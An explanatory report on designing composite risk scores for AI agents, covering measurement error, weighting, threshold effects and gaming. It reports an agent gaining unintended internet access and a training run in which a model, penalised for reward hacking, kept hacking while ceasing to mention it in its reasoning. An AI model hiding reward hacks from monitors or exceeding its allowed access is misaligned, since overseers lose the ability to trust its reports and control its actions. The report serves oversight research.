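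Monitoring also requires every step to work. On 20 September, a research agent gained limited internet access through a faulty network setting. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop for detected internet access and a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When a problem still needs a human decision, the 35 seconds start only after someone has made that decision.

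## How the rules respond to error, changed weights and gaming

The comparisons of P, Q and R so far assume exact component values and settled weights, but an assessor can misjudge an agent's access, and two sensible people can disagree about how much it should count. A developer who wants a better score may also find it easier to change the measurement than to reduce the risk. Some rules are much less affected by these problems than others.

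### Errors in the components

Suppose an agent's true risk is 50 on all three components, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the usual weights, the sum is right on average, and its standard deviation is

$$10\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 5.8$$

The sum is therefore less noisy than any single component, because the errors partly cancel.

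The maximum is too high on average, because the component with the largest upward error sets the score. With three equal components it overstates the risk by 0.85 standard deviations, so this agent would score 58.5 on average. With ten, the overstatement grows to 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) takes the 0.85 figure from research on a related problem, in which people who choose the option with the best estimate tend to be disappointed.

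Such errors can change decisions. An agent with a true risk of 35 on every component should be allowed to act alone under either rule. With errors of this size, it has a 67% chance of scoring 40 or more under the maximum and a 20% chance under the sum. Coarse ratings don't remove the problem. ARC, for example, takes the highest of twelve ratings. If all twelve should be 2 and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly rating each one 3, the agent has a 46% chance of being put in the top tier by mistake.

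The overstatement shrinks when one component is clearly the worst. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calls it the selection premium, the average amount by which the highest measured value exceeds the highest true value. With errors of 10 points, it is practically zero for P, 2.0 points for Q and 3.3 for R. In a correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) give a higher figure, 0.54 standard deviations when three true values are one standard deviation apart. But they compare the highest estimate with the true value of the option that produced it. In the same case, the highest estimate exceeds the true maximum, which a risk score is meant to measure, by only about 0.22 standard deviations on average.

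Errors may also be correlated, for instance if one language model judges every component and is generally too lenient. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the maximum overstates the risk of three equal components by 6.0 points instead of 8.5, but the standard deviation of the sum rises from 5.8 to 8.2. An operator who adds the components therefore has more reason to use separate sources for them.

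A lexicographic rule depends almost entirely on how well the operator measures the first component. In the equivalent weighted sum, capability, the first component, has a weight of 0.99, so an error of 10 points in capability moves the score by 9.9. The next table compares two agents. Each agent has the same score on all three of its components, but one agent is 10 points riskier than the other on every component. The percentages show how often each rule would rank the riskier agent as safer.

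| Rule | All errors 10 points | Capability error 3 points, others 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11% | 5% |
| Maximum | 17% | 14% |
| Lexicographic, capability first | 24% | 1% |

The lexicographic rule uses only one of the three measurements, so it does worst in the first case but best in the second, where the other two are unreliable. The second case is probably more realistic, since an operator can list an agent's permissions but has to estimate its goal drift.

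### Errors near a threshold

An agent whose true score is one standard deviation from a cut-off has a 16% chance of being scored on the wrong side of it, and at two standard deviations the chance is about 2%. The harm from such a mistake depends on the decision that the wrong score leads to. Suppose the assessor's estimate of P's capability has a standard deviation of 5 points and its conduct values are exact.

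| Rule | P acts alone | Human approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Sum with a cap from capability 90 | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| Sum with a gradual limit | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Access sets the highest tier | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cap is the most worrying of these, because an operator who adopted it to keep P from moving money would still let P do so unchecked in about one assessment in six. The gradual limit also gives inconsistent results, because P's score of 70 is exactly at the blocking threshold, but its errors nearly always lead to human approval. If a veto has to be abrupt, it is safer to base it on something the operator can verify, such as whether the agent can make payments at all.

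### Intervals for the whole score

An operator can also calculate a confidence interval for the score and withhold a verdict when the interval crosses the threshold. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) does this for a score that combines a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, where higher is better. The model passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it.

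They find that intervals can be badly wrong if the analyst assumes that errors in different parts of the score are independent. In simulations with a known true score, intervals that ignored the correlations contained that score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the scenario, instead of the intended 95%. Ignoring positive correlations made the intervals too narrow, and ignoring negative ones made them too wide.

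The same mistake affects chains of agents. Sokolov and colleagues multiply the scores of two linked agents, 0.913 and 0.906, to get 0.827 for the chain. The estimated correlation between the two scores is 0.71. If two links contribute equally to the uncertainty and their scores have correlation $\rho$, ignoring the correlation makes the interval too narrow by a share of

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

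which is about 24% here. The researchers report 23.6%. These "agents" were two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 loan applicants, so the example shows the effect of sharing test data and not how live agents interact.

The second example is closer to an agent like P. In 1,000 simulated episodes, one check decided whether an agent could take an action, and a later check tested whether the action matched what was authorised. The correlation was only 0.31, but ignoring it made the interval 11.0% too narrow. With a threshold of 0.77, the chain would have passed on the narrow interval, which started at 0.773, but the correct interval started at 0.768, so the result was inconclusive.

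For a worst-component score, the correlations hardly matter as long as one component is clearly the worst, because the others don't affect the result. Near a tie, the usual methods of calculating the interval become unreliable. When Sokolov and colleagues adjusted a test so that robustness and accuracy were about equal, the results of two standard methods differed by 27% for one model and 23% for the other. They recommend looking at the intervals for the separate components instead. An operator using the maximum should do this for R, whose components are only 10 points apart.

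### Changing the weights

P, Q and R show how fragile an additive ranking can be. If capability has weight $w$ and the other two components share the rest equally, the scores are

$$P = 2.5+92.5w,\qquad Q = 55-35w,\qquad R = 40+10w$$

Q and R swap ranks at a weight of 0.33, P and Q at 0.41, and P and R at 0.45. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the sum produces four different rankings and P goes from safest to riskiest. P's permissions are also sensitive to the weight. It may act alone at 0.40 but needs approval at 0.41, and nobody could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

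An analyst can report how often each ranking occurs across many sets of weights instead of defending one set. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) proposes this for comparing countries. The results below are for the three agents, assuming every possible combination of weights is equally likely.

| Order, safest first | Share of possible weights |
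|---|---|
| P, R, Q | 55% |
| Q, R, P | 30% |
| P, Q, R | 10% |
| Q, P, R | 5% |

Only a tenth of the possible weightings give the order P, Q, R, as the illustrative weights did. R is never the safest under the weighted sum, because any weights that give R a safer score than P also give Q a safer score than R. R is the safest of the three under the maximum, so no change of weights could make the sum agree with the maximum.

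The maximum and the lexicographic rule use no weights, although the lexicographic ranking depends on the order of priority. The design in which access sets the highest tier still averages the two conduct components, but no choice of weights for that average changes any of the three decisions.

A component's weight can also differ from its actual influence on the score. *Ratings and Rankings* finds that correlations between components usually prevent developers of an index from giving each component the importance they intended, whatever weights they choose. Suppose the components vary equally across a fleet, and agents with more access tend to have better conduct. Capability has a correlation of −0.5 with both non-compliance and inconsistency, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Capability has the largest weight, 0.4, but alone explains only about 5% of the variance in the scores,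 while non-compliance and inconsistency each explain about 33%. An operator who assigned access sensibly would therefore get a score that mostly measures conduct.

### Varying everything together

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), treats the choice of weights as one of several sources of uncertainty, along with how analysts normalise and aggregate the components. Its approach is to vary these choices together, recalculate the index many times and report the range of results. Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that substantially affect the results.

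P's score shows this. The table uses the three scalings from the discussion of additive scores, three weights for capability, and either the sum or the power mean with exponent 2.

| Scaling | Rule | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Sum | 30.3 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Original values | Exponent 2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 67.2 |
| Divided by the highest value | Sum | 33.3 | 42.8 | 52.3 |
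| Divided by the highest value | Exponent 2 | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| Min-max | Sum | 30.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Min-max | Exponent 2 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 70.7 |

P acts alone in four of the 18 cases, needs approval in twelve and is over the blocking threshold in two. The effect of one choice also depends on the others. With the original values and a weight of 0.3, switching from the sum to an exponent of 2 turns P from the safest agent into the riskiest, but with min-max scaling and the same weight, P is the safest under both rules.

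Sokolov and colleagues found large differences between rules in real data. They scored one credit model with three kinds of mean.

| Rule | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.535 | 0.492 to 0.567 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 | 0.603 to 0.661 |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 0.699 | 0.678 to 0.725 |

None of the intervals overlap. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would clearly fail under the geometric mean and clearly pass under the other two. In their simulated agent checks, changing only how they disturbed the data to test robustness raised every score by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval. A narrow interval is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method.

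A sensitivity analysis cannot vary every assumption, so *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, in the documentation for the index-building software COINr, suggests choosing those that have plausible alternatives and are practical to change. For a permission score, the operator should look first at how often the decision changes, because a shift in the score from 50 to 60 does not by itself change what the agent may do.

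### Improving the score instead of the agent

Once a score determines pay or permissions, developers have a reason to work on whatever raises it with the least effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying for measured results draws effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

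A simplified version of their model shows what happens under an additive score. Suppose a developer earns $\beta$ for each point by which the total falls. Lowering component $i$ by $e_i$ points costs $\frac{1}{2}k_i e_i^2$, so each further point costs more than the last. The most profitable reduction is

$$e_i = \frac{\beta\,w_i}{k_i}$$

If $k_i$ is ten times as high for capability as for non-compliance, perhaps because customers want the tools that make the agent dangerous, the developer will cut non-compliance by 7.5 points for every point it cuts from capability. The formula accounts for the harm each component causes only through its weight.

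R's developer faces this kind of choice. R scores 44 and needs to score just below 40 to act alone. The developer can get it there by cutting capability by 10 points or non-compliance by 13.3 points. If each point of capability costs \$5,000 to cut and each point of non-compliance \$1,000, the first option costs about \$50,000 and the second about \$13,000, so the developer will choose the second and leave R's access as it is.

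Under the maximum, R scores 50 because of its capability, so R's developer has to cut R's access first to lower the score. This directs effort to the highest-scoring component, which may not be the most harmful one. Q's developer, for instance, would have to work on Q's rule-breaking.

Cut-offs create a different incentive. If the cut-off is 40, a developer whose agent scores 44 has a strong reason to lower the score by 4 points but little reason to lower it further. A developer whose agent scores 65 may not try to lower it. Operators should therefore expect many agents to score just below 40.

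Some agents will score below the threshold of 40 by luck. If the measured total has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, an agent with a true score of 44 has a 25% chance of scoring below 40 in one assessment. If the developer can repeat the assessment five times and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to 76%. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, since the lowest of five scores understates the risk by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or nearly 7 points. The operator can prevent this by recording every attempt and using the average. Requiring the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to be below 40 would also help, by reducing this agent's chance of passing in five attempts to about 5%.

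### When training hides the misconduct

Gaming doesn't require a dishonest developer, because training can produce it. Google published evidence of this in October 2026 along with its model Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the model was penalized for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

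According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

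In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was one small run, so the percentages may not carry over to other models, but the direction matches what Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict.

Recorded non-compliance may fall while conduct gets worse, which would make a composite score misleadingly low. Suppose an operator measures R's non-compliance by reading its reasoning, and both of Google's percentage changes apply to R. The recorded value falls from 40 to 15.6, while the true value rises to 50.4. R's additive score drops from 44 to 36.7, so R is allowed to act alone, although its true score is 47.1.

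The maximum would still be 50, because R's capability sets it, and under the design in which access sets the highest tier, R would still need human approval. Neither rule detects the deception, but both limit what R can gain from it, since a false record can never score higher than a genuine one. Under the sum, conduct accounts for up to 60 points, so a developer has a lot to gain by making it look good. This is a reason to limit credit for conduct even if an operator believes that genuine good conduct makes an agent safer.

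A developer could also game access by splitting P into one agent that approves payments and another that sends them. Each would have a lower capability score than P. If the two can instruct each other, the operator should score them as one agent.

### What to report beside the total

A total is much more useful if the reader can see how it was calculated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already reports separate results for AI models. Its page for Gemini 4 Neon gives 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. An average of the three would have no clear meaning, because the first two are the chance that one attempt breaks the model's safeguards and the third is the share of runs in which an agent cheated.

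If the standard error of each total is 3 points and the operator vetoes any capability score above 80 and any conduct component score above 50, a report on P, Q and R could look like this.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive total | 39.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| 95% interval | 33.6 to 45.4 | 35.1 to 46.9 | 38.1 to 49.9 |
| Capability | 95 | 20 | 50 |
| Non-compliance | 2 | 60 | 40 |
| Goal inconsistency | 3 | 50 | 40 |
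| Veto triggered | Capability | Non-compliance | None |
| Concentration | 91 | 35 | 10 |

All three intervals contain 40, so the totals don't justify treating P differently from the other two. The rest of the report does.

The last row is AURA's concentration coefficient, which Satta Chiris and Mishra interpret together with the total. When the total is high, they recommend broad safeguards if concentration is low, and the strongest safeguards on the few worst items if it is high. In their example of an agent that fills in sign-up forms, the total is 58 and the variance is 0.07, which gives a coefficient of about 53. The largest risks are consent, at 0.80, and autonomy, at 0.72, so the agent must confirm the email address with the user before it submits anything.

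The coefficient cannot replace the profile, because it doesn't identify which component is high. An agent with capability 100 and perfect conduct has a coefficient of 98, and so does one with no dangerous capability and the worst possible conduct.

Sokolov and colleagues would also attach a signed certificate to each score. It lists the model version, the test data, the aggregation rule and the method used to calculate the interval, and in their example it expires after 90 days. A certificate for an agent should also list the permissions it had when tested, so that a change in access invalidates the old score.

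### Checking a rule against incidents

None of this shows that a rule predicts harm. To test that, an operator needs each agent's component values and permissions from before an incident, the number of tasks it performed, and the loss from each failure. The data also has to include agents that had no incidents, because an operator who records only failures cannot tell whether high-scoring agents are more harmful or just more common.

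The operator can then check whether losses per task rise from one tier to the next. Suppose agents in one tier have an incident once in 10,000 tasks and agents in the next have twice as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 245,000 tasks in each tier, which would produce about 74 incidents in total. Few operators will have that many serious incidents, so most would need to pool their records with others and agree on what counts as an incident.

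The score also affects the evidence used to judge it. A blocked agent causes no losses, and human reviewers stop some failures by agents that need approval. Low losses in a strict tier could therefore mean that the tier works or that it is unnecessary. Operators can partly tell these apart by recording every action that a reviewer rejects and estimating the loss it would have caused. They also need to audit a random sample of actions by agents that act without approval, because otherwise the agents with the least supervision will appear to have the fewest failures.

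The most direct test of compensation is to compare agents that have the same total score but differ in how concentrated their risk is in a few components. If the additive rule is right, an agent like P should cause the same average loss per task as one that scores 39.5 on every component. If agents whose risk is concentrated in access cause larger losses, the rule lets good conduct offset too much of that risk, and the size of the difference would help the operator decide how much to reduce the offset.
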